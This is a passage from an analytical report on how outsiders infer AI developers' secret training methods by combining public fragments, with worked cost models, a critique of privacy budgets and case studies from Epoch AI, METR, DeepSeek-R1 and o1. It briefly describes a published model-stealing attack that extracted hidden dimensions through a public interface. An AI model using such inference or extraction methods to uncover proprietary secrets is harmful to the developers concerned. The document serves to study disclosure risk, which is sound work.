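The last term is 1 here, while I(S;B) is 0. A reviewer who rates B alone estimates I(S;B). A reviewer who assumes, as Quist recommends, that the reader already knows all the related material estimates I(S;B|A). The two reviewers can give the same file opposite ratings without either making a mistake.

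A developer could create such a pair by accident. Suppose it replaces the layer names in its logs with randomly assigned codes and keeps a list that translates them back. The log shows that components 4 and 9 use a new number format, but doesn't identify them. The list shows that component 4 is an attention layer, but contains nothing about number formats. Each file looks harmless, but an intruder who takes both learns where the company uses the format. The example depends on the codes being random, because if they followed the order of the layers, an intruder could infer something about the components from the log alone.

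Fragments can also overlap. If a job posting and a conference paper both show that the company uses a particular format, a reader who has seen one learns nothing more about that fact from the other. The table compares such overlapping fragments with the two shares and with two fragments that answer separate questions.

| Relationship between A and B | A alone | B alone | Both together | Gain over the sum |
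|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of a one-bit secret | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | +1 |
| Separate halves of a two-bit secret | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0 |
| Copies of a one-bit secret | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 |

Adding up separate ratings gives the right total only in the middle row. It misses the danger of shares and counts copies twice. Outsiders can also double-count copies. If the many references to Engram in DeepSeek's code all had the same origin, for example, they provided little more evidence than one reference would.

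A revealing set is a minimal group of assets that together disclose a protected fact. The two shares form one revealing set because both are needed to recover the secret. Each copy is a revealing set by itself, so restricting one does not protect the fact while the other remains public.

### What a bit is worth to a rival

The next step is to estimate what it would cost a rival to resolve the remaining uncertainty. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel did something similar for databases. Their method assigns a cost to each step of reasoning and each fact that a reader has to assume, and a designer could decide that a secret was safe enough if the total was high. For a training recipe, the obvious measure is the cost of the experiments needed to test the remaining possibilities.

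Suppose a secret recipe depends on six design choices, including the number format, the optimiser and the data filtering method, and each choice has four plausible options. A rival who knows only the options faces 4⁶ = 4,096 candidate recipes, or 12 bits of uncertainty. A small training run costs $50,000 and shows whether one candidate is correct. The rival has $1 million, enough for 20 tests.

The rival then collects fragments. Each one correctly answers a different yes-or-no question about the recipe and halves the number of remaining candidates, whatever the other fragments have shown.

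| Fragments collected | Candidates left | Cost of testing them all | Chance that 20 tests find the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 | $204.8 million | 0.5% |
| 4 | 256 | $12.8 million | 8% |
| 6 | 64 | $3.2 million | 31% |
| 7 | 32 | $1.6 million | 63% |
| 8 | 16 | $0.8 million | 100% |

After seven fragments, the rival cannot afford to test every candidate, but after the eighth it can, with $200,000 left over. Each fragment contains one bit, and any of the eight could have arrived last. The threshold depends on the rival's budget. With $2 million, the rival could have tested every candidate after the seventh fragment, so a reviewer cannot find the threshold by studying the files.

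The threshold is also less abrupt for a rival willing to risk failure. The chance of success doubles with each fragment until the last, and reaches 63 per cent at the seventh. A developer that becomes concerned only when a rival can be sure of success may therefore be too late.

Real fragments are less reliable than this. If each one is right nine times in ten, it provides about 0.53 bits of information instead of 1, and all eight would be right only 43 per cent of the time. A rival who trusted all eight would spend $0.8 million on the last 16 candidates, and more often than not the true recipe would not be among them.

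### When a rival can test choices separately

The example so far assumes that a test shows only whether all six choices are right together. But some choices may be independent of one another. If the best data filter is the same whatever the optimiser, the rival can compare the four filters before settling anything else. If all six choices are like this, the rival can settle each one with four tests and the whole recipe with 24, at a total cost of $1.2 million, without collecting any fragments.

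Most recipes probably fall between these extremes. For example, some optimisers may work better than others with a short number format, so a rival might have to test the optimiser and the format together.

| How the rival must test the choices | Tests without fragments | Cost | Fragments needed to get down to 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 6 × 4 = 24 | $1.2 million | 2 |
| In pairs | 3 × 16 = 48 | $2.4 million | 4 |
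| In threes | 2 × 64 = 128 | $6.4 million | 6 |
| All six together | 4,096 | $204.8 million | 8 |

The last column assumes that each fragment halves the options within one group and that the fragments apply to the groups where they save the most tests. The rival could also skip the last test in each group, because if every other option has failed, the remaining one must be right. That would reduce the first row to 18 tests, or $0.9 million, so the rival would need no fragments. The other rows would still need the same number of fragments.

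The rival starts with 12 bits of uncertainty in every row, so bits alone don't measure how well protected a recipe is. They are also a poor measure of a fragment's value to the rival. If the rival has to test all six choices together, the first fragment removes 2,048 tests that would have cost $102.4 million, but raises the rival's chance of success only from about 0.5 to 1 per cent. If it can test the choices one at a time, the first fragment saves only two tests, or $100,000, but that is half the saving the rival needs to bring the search within its budget.

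A fragment can be valuable even if it rules out no candidates. Suppose the developer's public paper on an optimiser (asset B) shows that the best optimiser does not depend on the other choices. The paper may contain no bits about the secret recipe, because it need not reveal which optimiser the recipe uses, but it still reduces the search from 4,096 tests to 4 for the optimiser and 1,024 for the other five choices. If similar papers showed the same for every choice, the cost of the search would fall from $204.8 million to $1.2 million. A reviewer who looks only for disclosed settings would approve all of these papers.

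### Why privacy budgets do not transfer directly

Statisticians have a well-tested way to keep track of many small disclosures. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) introduces the problem with the example of an employer that pays for health benefits and can see how many employees are receiving antenatal care. If the number goes up on the day a new employee starts work, the employer can guess that the new employee is pregnant, even though the number alone seems to reveal nothing about any individual.

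Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each published figure. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one person's data. A method M of publishing results is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours x and x′ and every possible output y,

P[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) = y]

Epsilon (ε) is the privacy loss. At a loss of 0.1, changing one person's data can make any output at most about 1.11 times as likely. At a loss of zero, the output does not depend on that person's data.

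Steinke proves the composition theorem, under which the total loss is at most the sum of the separate losses if an organisation runs several such methods independently on the same data. The probability of a series of independent outputs is the product of their separate probabilities. Changing one person's data multiplies each probability by at most e^ε, where each method has its own ε, so it multiplies the product by at most e raised to the sum of the ε values. Murtagh and Vadhan (2015), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, cite a similar rule for a looser definition that allows a small probability of failure, and under that rule the failure probabilities also add up.

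An organisation can therefore set a total loss, known as a privacy budget, and divide it among its publications. The more publications share the budget, the less accurate each one is. A single count published with a total loss of 1 needs noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 people, while twelve monthly counts with the same total need about 17 each. Different organisations can also publish figures about the same people without coordinating, because the loss from combining the figures is at most the sum of their separate losses. This would be very useful to a company whose departments release material separately.

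The theorem does not apply to the secret-sharing example, because both shares depend on the same coin toss. Each share has a privacy loss of zero by itself, since it is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. If the theorem applied, the two shares together would also have a loss of zero, but they reveal the secret. *APEx* (2017), which concerns tools for exploring data privately, states explicitly that the methods must use independent randomness, although a later method may use an earlier result. The log with randomly coded components and its translation list break this condition, because both use the same random codes.

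A more basic problem is that most research fragments contain no randomness. If a configuration file names the optimiser, the probability of that text appearing is one under a recipe that uses the optimiser and zero under any other. No finite ε covers a change from zero to one, so one such file would exceed any budget. The company cannot simply add noise, because randomly altered settings would make a training job fail or go wrong, and a job posting that named a randomly chosen number format would attract the wrong engineers.

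Differential privacy also protects a different kind of secret. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes it as a way to measure the risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset. Statistics about a large group can remain accurate because one person hardly affects them, but a training recipe is not one record among thousands. If a developer treated the whole recipe as a single record, its publications would have to look nearly the same whichever recipe it used, and a research paper that met this standard would have little to report.

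A company could keep a budget but drop the noise, for instance by assigning each asset one point and stopping publication at a fixed total. But that total might not match what the assets reveal together. It would count copies of the same fact twice, undercount shares, and add nothing extra for a paper that lets a rival test design choices separately.

A developer could still use differential privacy for some of its statistics. If it published the number of failed training runs each month, adding enough noise would hide whether any particular run was among them. But if a thousand runs used the same number format, statistics that protected each run could still reveal the format, because differential privacy does not hide patterns that many records share.

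## What outsiders have inferred about AI developers

Outsiders have learned a good deal about what AI developers build, buy and sell, but much less about how they train their models. They have worked from job postings, construction and spending records, the behaviour of finished models, and figures that developers chose to publish. In several of the best-known cases, they found the answer in a single source, so there was no mosaic effect.

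### Job postings

The research organisation Epoch AI published two studies of job postings in 2026. For the first, Denain and Hutcheson collected open roles in early March from leading developers, including OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), xAI and Google DeepMind. They counted the roles by function and read individual descriptions for clues. They do not give a total, but they say OpenAI's 21 chip-development roles made up 3 per cent of its listings, which implies about 700 postings there alone.

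Outsiders' firmest findings concern business strategy. Within a year, sales and related roles grew from 17 to 31 per cent of Anthropic's job openings and from 18 to 28 per cent of OpenAI's. This shift is visible only when many advertisements are counted together, much as the Atomic Energy Commission feared that enough shipping records would reveal a total.

The product findings relied more on combining details. The posting for a camera software engineer was one of 15 that OpenAI had open for a consumer device. It described a battery-powered portable product, another posting involved running AI models on the device, and a third mentioned custom chips. Denain and Hutcheson inferred that the device would have its own AI chip, and took two hardware and operations roles in Singapore as a sign that OpenAI was moving towards manufacturing. This is a modest mosaic effect, although all the postings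 came from one careers page. OpenAI had no such product on sale at the time, so Denain and Hutcheson could not check the description.

The postings gave only hints about training methods, mostly about reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Anthropic was hiring for a team that builds environments for this kind of training, and for another, called Universes, that builds realistic settings for long tasks. OpenAI wanted researchers for a "Synthetic RL" team working on self-play, simulators and synthetic feedback. Each finding came directly from a single posting. A rival could learn from them what OpenAI was trying, but not which attempts had worked or with what settings.

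Denain and Hutcheson warn that a job posting describes a role a company wants to fill, not its current staff. Twenty openings could mean a large team that is growing or one that does not exist yet, and one listing could lead to ten hires or none. An absence of postings is just as ambiguous. xAI listed 27 openings for people who produce or label training data, while OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind listed no dedicated roles of this kind. Those three companies also use human labelling on a large scale, but tend to outsource it or hire less visibly.

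In June, Wu and colleagues examined 1,604 job postings from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. They could compare some of their inferences with financial reports. Z.ai's sales and marketing vacancies were mostly for selling to businesses, while MiniMax's were mostly in marketing. In 2025, Z.ai earned 73.7 per cent of its revenue by running models on its customers' own infrastructure, and MiniMax earned about 70 per cent from consumer products. MiniMax also advertised more jobs abroad and earned 73 per cent of its revenue internationally, compared with 9.8 per cent for Z.ai. The agreement is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if the researchers had written down their predictions before seeing the accounts.

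Wu and colleagues had less evidence about training. In one posting, Z.ai boasted that the team had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Chinese chips, which is again a direct disclosure from one source. Wu and colleagues' best guess was that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pretrain large ones. GLM-Image has 16 billion parameters, probably between a tenth and a hundredth as many as Z.ai's largest models, so the posting could not confirm or refute that guess. None of the postings showed how much foreign cloud computing the companies rent, which matters for US export controls.

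One of their comparisons also shows that the way missing information is handled can greatly change a result. If postings that give no figure are counted as zero, American developers asked for an average of 5.5 years' experience and Chinese developers for 1.6, a gap of 3.9 years. Among postings that do give a figure, the Chinese average is 3.4 years and the gap is 2.1.

### Computing power

The computing power a developer has limits how large a model it can train. When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, outsiders can estimate how much computation the training used. Epoch AI multiplies the number of parameters (the model's weights) by the number of training tokens and then by six. Six approximates the number of arithmetic operations each parameter takes part in per token, with about two used to make a prediction and about four to calculate how to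 adjust the parameter. For a DeepSeek model from May 2024 that used 21 billion parameters at a time and trained on 8.1 trillion tokens, this gives about 1.02 × 10²⁴ operations.

Z.ai's GLM-4 was harder to estimate because the company had published only one of the two numbers, a training set of ten trillion tokens. For the parameter count, Epoch AI used a speculative estimate of 200 billion, which it considered plausible even though the estimate cited no source. The result was 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. This inference did need two sources, since neither number gives the answer alone, but it is no more reliable than the guess about parameters. If GLM-4 had 100 billion parameters, the true figure would be half as large. Someone who saw only the two final estimates might think them equally well founded.

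Outsiders can also estimate computing capacity from data center buildings. Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers database, launched in November 2025, combines satellite images with permits and company announcements. Cooling equipment is especially useful because almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it is often visible from above. Suppose a satellite image shows 100 cooling units, and a permit identifies them as a type that removes up to 2 megawatts of heat per unit. The site could run at up to about 200 megawatts. If each AI chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment, the site could support up to about 100,000 chips.

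This is a clear mosaic effect. The image shows the number of units, the permit gives their capacity, and an analyst who knows which chips are used can estimate computing from power. Job postings can add a location. Wu and colleagues found a DeepSeek advertisement for a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia, from which an analyst would know which region to search. The errors also combine. The owner may have installed spare cooling units or left some halls empty, and two generations of chip can do very different amounts of work with the same electricity. Later images and company statements can correct the power estimate more easily than the computing estimate.

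Spending reports can show how a company divides its computing between activities. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in the previous year, mostly on research and development, and that final training runs for released models accounted for only a minority of the research share. Much of the rest went on experiments. A finished recipe would let a rival skip some of those experiments, so the estimate indicates how much the recipe is worth. Like the permits and satellite images, the estimate reveals nothing about the recipe itself.

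### Interfaces and test scores

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used the outputs available to customers through OpenAI's public interface to work out the exact hidden dimension of several models. The hidden dimension is how many numbers a model uses to represent each token as it passes from layer to layer. It was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, two older models. The researchers also found the figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was in wide use at the time, but withheld it.

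OpenAI confirmed the results, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make such measurements harder. Developers seldom confirm outside findings about a secret design so directly. The leak came from the interface alone, so the remedy was to change the interface. A reviewer looking for dangerous combinations of documents would not have found it. The hidden dimension is also only one part of an architecture, and it reveals nothing about the training data or the optimiser.

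Test scores are weaker evidence of how developers train their models. In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for changes in the pace of progress on four measures of capability. It found an acceleration around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. But an index based on a coding test called WeirdML showed no acceleration. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow external tools. Epoch AI suggests developers may not have aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions.

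A reader can therefore learn something about training from where scores rise and where they do not. But the scores reflect several changes that happened within the same few months, so the effect of each is hard to separate. Developers used more reinforcement learning and more computing per answer, and their models began to produce reasoning text.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments by a pseudonymous writer, added a similar argument about Anthropic in November 2026. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Many people attributed the later change to AI coding agents that were speeding up Anthropic's research. nostalgebraist asks why it should not simply be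 large-scale reinforcement learning arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

The argument depends on combining both companies' scores with knowledge of what OpenAI did in 2024. A rival could use it to estimate when Anthropic made a technique work at scale. But the public scores fit both explanations, and coding agents and reinforcement learning may each have contributed.

### METR's calculation from OpenAI's losses

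On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives results for the company's base models going back to GPT-3.5. A base model has finished pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Competitors could otherwise only have guessed at these figures. Pachocki acknowledged that they give "competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but considered shared safety measures more urgent, and proposed that developers use the same measure to compare models and set common limits.

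The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. It is the average, across all tokens in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token after reading the ones before it (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower figure means better prediction. The table lists approximate values from OpenAI's post, as given in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), with the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each corresponds to.

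| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that started producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Two days later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Denain had also worked on both job-posting studies. Cotra and Denain plotted the losses of 13 models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines, leaving an unreleased internal model out of the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. A drop from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one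 year at the later rate.

The ratio is less certain than its decimal place suggests. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR gives a range of about four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. The fit is difficult partly because the earlier period does not look much like a straight line, so the slower line averages an early drop with a long flat stretch. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 already differ by 0.08, more than the slower line would produce in three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 then differed little from GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

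OpenAI had published both the losses and the dates in one chart and had itself pointed out the acceleration. METR quantified the acceleration using only that chart, so its calculation did not depend on a mosaic effect. Arithmetic alone can make a published chart more informative.

The cause of the acceleration remained unknown. Raschka would have liked to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would help show whether OpenAI had found better methods or used more computing. The test text also came from OpenAI's own code, so if the company had put more code into its training data, the loss on this text could have fallen faster than the loss on ordinary prose. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as an example of unglamorous work that may still bring gains.

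Mowshowitz reports two doubts about the measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, since OpenAI admits it had little text to test on.

Public research suggests a possible cause, though only by analogy. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. An outsider might therefore suspect that OpenAI had improved its data. But the study's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about a hundred-thousandth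 of Epoch AI's estimate for the 2024 DeepSeek model, and the balance could be different at full scale or inside a company with its own data.

### Comparing losses with capability scores

The published losses revealed more once readers compared them with test results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The scores alone show that o3 is better, but not which stage of training made the difference. Combined with the losses, which suggest two similar models, they indicate that most of the improvement came after pretraining. Lorica attributes much of it to reinforcement learning.

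This is a small mosaic effect. OpenAI had already said that it used reinforcement learning to train o3, so the comparison revealed more about how much the technique helped than about whether OpenAI had used it. Some of the difference comes from the long reasoning that o3 writes before it answers. Competitors still could not tell which tasks OpenAI had used or how it had scored the attempts.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the same interpretation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December and stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, Kaplan wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly increased capability scores while hardly changing the loss. This supports the general method of comparing loss with capability scores, but it does not confirm how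 much of o3's gain came from any one source.

In the same comparison, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in 2026, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index showed a matching change in trend. Techkoll reports that three METR researchers have tentatively suggested an explanation, which is that models also differ in how well they use additional output, and OpenAI has improved more slowly at this than at pretraining. METR published this as a hypothesis, with less review than its usual reports.

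Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure capability gains that loss does not capture. The paper used models whose weights anyone can download, so outsiders can calculate the loss themselves without relying on the developer to publish it. Among models with the same loss, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as they did for the best open models overall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to closed models, whose training outsiders know least about.

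### Guesses built from several sources

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, tried to explain the fall in OpenAI's loss by combining METR's chart with a remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman had described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the bend in the chart. Trade publications had reported that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining in the two years before Spud. gw used the labels on OpenAI's chart to estimate that Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra were five or six months apart. That is long enough for a major training run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three or four months.

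gw concluded that OpenAI had probably solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used computing power it already had for a few larger runs, some of which may have overlapped. No single source contained this account. It is also the nearest of these cases to an inference about a training recipe, and nobody at OpenAI has publicly confirmed it. gw does not claim that it is definitely true, only that other explanations should have to beat it.

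Even if gw is right, the inference gives a history of the work, not a method. None of the sources identifies the pretraining problem or the research that solved it, and a competitor would need both to repeat the improvement. The evidence also varies in quality. The chart contains measurements, Brockman's remark broadly described his own company's product, and the length of a major training run is an outside estimate. These pieces are consistent with one another, but also with some other accounts, including one in which OpenAI improved its data at the same time.

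In *dprkay's Shortform*, another LessWrong commenter, dprkay (2026), tried to identify models that METR had deliberately left unnamed. dprkay used an Anthropic model to redraw a METR chart in which some of Anthropic's models had labels such as "Model 2". Two of these had the same dates as public models and scores that differed by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the trend shown. dprkay took them to be different saved versions of the same pretrained models. dprkay also guessed that "Model 4" belonged to Anthropic's Mythos series, because of its timing and high score.

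The chart gives dates and scores without names, and public announcements give names and dates, so the date links the two, as the staff number does in the payroll example. A matching date is much weaker evidence than a matching staff number, however, because a company can have two separate models ready at once. Anthropic has not confirmed either guess. To prevent such matching, METR would have had to blur the dates as well as remove the names.

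Outsiders sometimes try to infer what a redacted document contains. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who strongly suspected that the full version of METR's report on Anthropic included the company's perplexity scores, because an evaluator would naturally examine them. Calvin had no private information. Four days after Mowshowitz's article, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, which showed that the company kept such figures but not whether METR's report included them.

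### The plateau that was not there

In 2025 many commentators concluded that pretraining had stopped producing much improvement, because GPT-4.5 had disappointed them despite being much larger than its predecessors, GPT-5 did not seem to use a much better base model, and most of the visible progress came from reinforcement learning. Some inferred that OpenAI now expected little from further pretraining.

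OpenAI's figures later showed that an observation by outsiders was largely correct, but that the conclusion they drew from it was wrong. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, with GPT-4.5 as an exception. From GPT-5.3 onwards, however, the loss fell sharply. Raschka, who had argued throughout 2025 that pretraining was not plateauing, welcomed the figures as rare evidence from a closed developer.

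The commentators had treated one company's products as evidence about the limits of a technique. Most of their fragments described the same few OpenAI models, so they were more like copies than independent evidence, even though they seemed to support one another. A second company's results would have been a better check. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat, but Anthropic did not publish its loss curve until December 2026.

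## Whether fragments are enough to reproduce a method

A competitor that learns what a developer is doing still has to make it work. Reasoning models are a good test of how hard this is, because OpenAI announced the first one with few details and DeepSeek later published a detailed account of how it built a similar model.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI announced its o1 model on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) gives results on AIME, a mathematics exam for the best American high-school students. GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74 per cent with one attempt at each. OpenAI credited large-scale reinforcement learning, which taught the model to make better use of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Two graphs showed accuracy rising steadily as OpenAI used more computing power for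 this training and as the model spent more time on each problem.

In the announcement, OpenAI did not name the training algorithm, describe the training problems or explain how it scored the model's attempts. It published a few chains of thought as examples but otherwise hid them from users, who saw a summary written by the model. It cited user experience, the option of monitoring the hidden text for signs of manipulation, and competitive advantage. A rival with access to the full reasoning could have trained its own model on it.

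### What outsiders guessed

Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, a newsletter article, combined the announcement with OpenAI's prices, its comments to developers and its earlier research. The version on sale cost $60 per million output tokens, although the article estimated that the model was no larger than GPT-4o. It guessed that the extra computing went into writing several candidates for each reasoning step and scoring them before continuing. An earlier OpenAI paper had described a tool for this scoring, a process reward model, which rates every step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Because OpenAI had said that o1 was a single model, the article supposed that it both wrote and scored the candidates.

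The article added that OpenAI had probably paid skilled people to write out complex reasoning. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that OpenAI had published little about the training and reported that observers suspected it had used examples produced by people.

*Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, December 2024) sets out a roadmap for reproducing o1. A developer would first teach a model human-like habits, such as breaking a problem into parts and checking its own work. The researchers found six such habits in the examples OpenAI had published. The developer would then design rewards, preferably for individual steps, use them to guide a search through many possible solutions, and train the model on what the search found. The researchers borrowed the pairing of search and learning from AlphaGo Zero, a program that had reached superhuman strength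 at the board game Go.

*o1 a technical primer*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, drew a simpler conclusion from the announcement. It held that o1 used no explicit search algorithm and that reinforcement learning had made the model better at trying alternatives within its chain of thought.

The Interconnects article used the most sources, but some were weak evidence. A product's price depends on what customers will pay as well as what it costs to run, and an old research paper shows methods a company once tried but may not have used in the end.

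### What DeepSeek found

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained two reasoning models. The company trained the first, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning alone to a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without first showing it any worked solutions.

At each training step, the model answered 32 questions 16 times each. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one, and for code, it ran tests. A second reward, with equal weight, encouraged the model to keep its reasoning separate from its answer. An algorithm called GRPO then compared each answer with the other answers to the same question:

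A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 16 answers. Suppose all 16 have the right format, four are correct and earn 1, and the other twelve earn 0. Each correct answer then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, their rewards don't differ and the model has nothing to learn from them. The questions therefore have to be at a difficulty where the model succeeds only some of the time.

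R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 training steps, slightly above the figure OpenAI had published for o1. DeepSeek concluded that the keys were hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power, not large-scale human annotation.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning. At first these examples lowered the AIME score to 59 per cent, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the set. Further training raised the score to 79.8 per cent.

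Early in R1's development, DeepSeek tried process reward models and tree search and dropped both. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons. General reasoning is hard to divide into clear steps, and intermediate steps are hard to check for correctness. A model can also learn to exploit a process reward model, earning high scores without reasoning better. Tree search explores many continuations of a partial answer and needs a second model to estimate which are promising. DeepSeek found this second model hard to train.

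These failures do not prove that OpenAI avoided either technique. OpenAI reported in its announcement that o1's AIME score rose to 93 per cent when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 answers to each problem. But a competitor only needs a method that works, even if it differs from the original.

### Hints, independent work and knowing that it is possible

DeepSeek's paper appeared four months after OpenAI's announcement, which had narrowed the search to reinforcement learning on long chains of thought and shown that more computing kept improving the results. This was useful, but it left almost every practical choice open.

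DeepSeek's own work supplied most of the rest. In 2024 its researchers had published GRPO, an algorithm that needs less compute than the older PPO, and the company had a strong pretrained model to start from. It skipped the worked solutions because its researchers suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model tried. Many outsiders, by contrast, thought OpenAI's method included such examples.

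DeepSeek may also have benefited from the outputs of OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers generated by those models, though it says it did not include this text deliberately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list distillation from reasoning models (training another model on their outputs) among the innovations behind DeepSeek's success. However, the distillation described in *DeepSeek-R1* used R1's outputs to train smaller models, so it is not evidence that DeepSeek copied o1.

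The announcement also showed that the goal was achievable. Suppose a developer sees five possible ways to train a reasoning model and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that exactly one works, with each equally likely. Its first attempt has a 6 per cent chance of success. If two attempts fail, the third still has only about a 7 per cent chance, and a manager might reasonably stop. If a rival's announcement convinces the developer that one of the five must work, the first attempt has a 20 per cent chance, and after two failures the third has a 33 per cent chance. The announcement makes persistence much more worthwhile, even though it rules out none of the five methods. DeepSeek did persist after two failures, though its researchers might have done so anyway.

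Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this with the four-minute mile, a barrier that other runners tried harder to break once someone had broken it. Several developers released reasoning models within months of o1, and some of those models used several times less training computation. Epoch AI also repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique about two weeks after the announcement. If that is true, Anthropic must already have had most of what it needed.

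Nobody can measure exactly how much each source influenced R1, because we can't observe how 2024 would have gone without o1. The most likely account is that independent work supplied most of R1's method, while OpenAI supplied a direction and a reason to keep going. The more elaborate outside guesses about o1 seem to have added little, since DeepSeek succeeded without the techniques they emphasised.

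Epoch AI's other example, from biology, suggests how much a broad description leaves out. A small academic team spent about seven months trying to match AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. The team knew AlphaFold 2's general design but not its specific architecture or training innovations. The team's own program, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90.2 per cent for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold may have used about half as much computing, so missing knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

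### The Nth Country Experiment

The US government had investigated the same question with a much more dangerous secret, the design of a nuclear weapon. In spring 1964, the laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two young physicists to produce a credible design from public information. Officials wanted to know whether a country with limited resources could do it. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified records, the physicists were David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently completed doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

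The participants had unclassified computing and technical support but could read only open literature. They had to avoid classified information and communicate with the supervising committee in writing, so an expert's facial expression could not reveal whether a guess was right.

The laboratory had planned for the work to last one year, but it continued until April 1967 and took about three person-years. It ended with a hypothetical test, in which specialists assessed the design on paper. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, later told officials that the experiment had succeeded. Dobson recalled decades later that Frank had privately told the participants that their design would have made "a pretty impressive bang". A State Department notice also called the design workable.

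Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, doubts in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that the released evidence supports so much confidence. Censors removed the passages that would show how well the design worked. In the remaining text, the reviewers say their detailed calculations disagreed with the participants' figures, and they call the participants' confidence in the expected result unwarranted. Wellerstein adds that American and Soviet designers gained their confidence from thousands of test explosions.

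The National Security Archive's newer documents strengthen the case that the experiment succeeded, because they show that the laboratory itself described it as a success. They do not include the calculations. The experiment is therefore good evidence that capable outsiders can produce a serious design from public material, but weaker evidence that they can know how well the design will perform.

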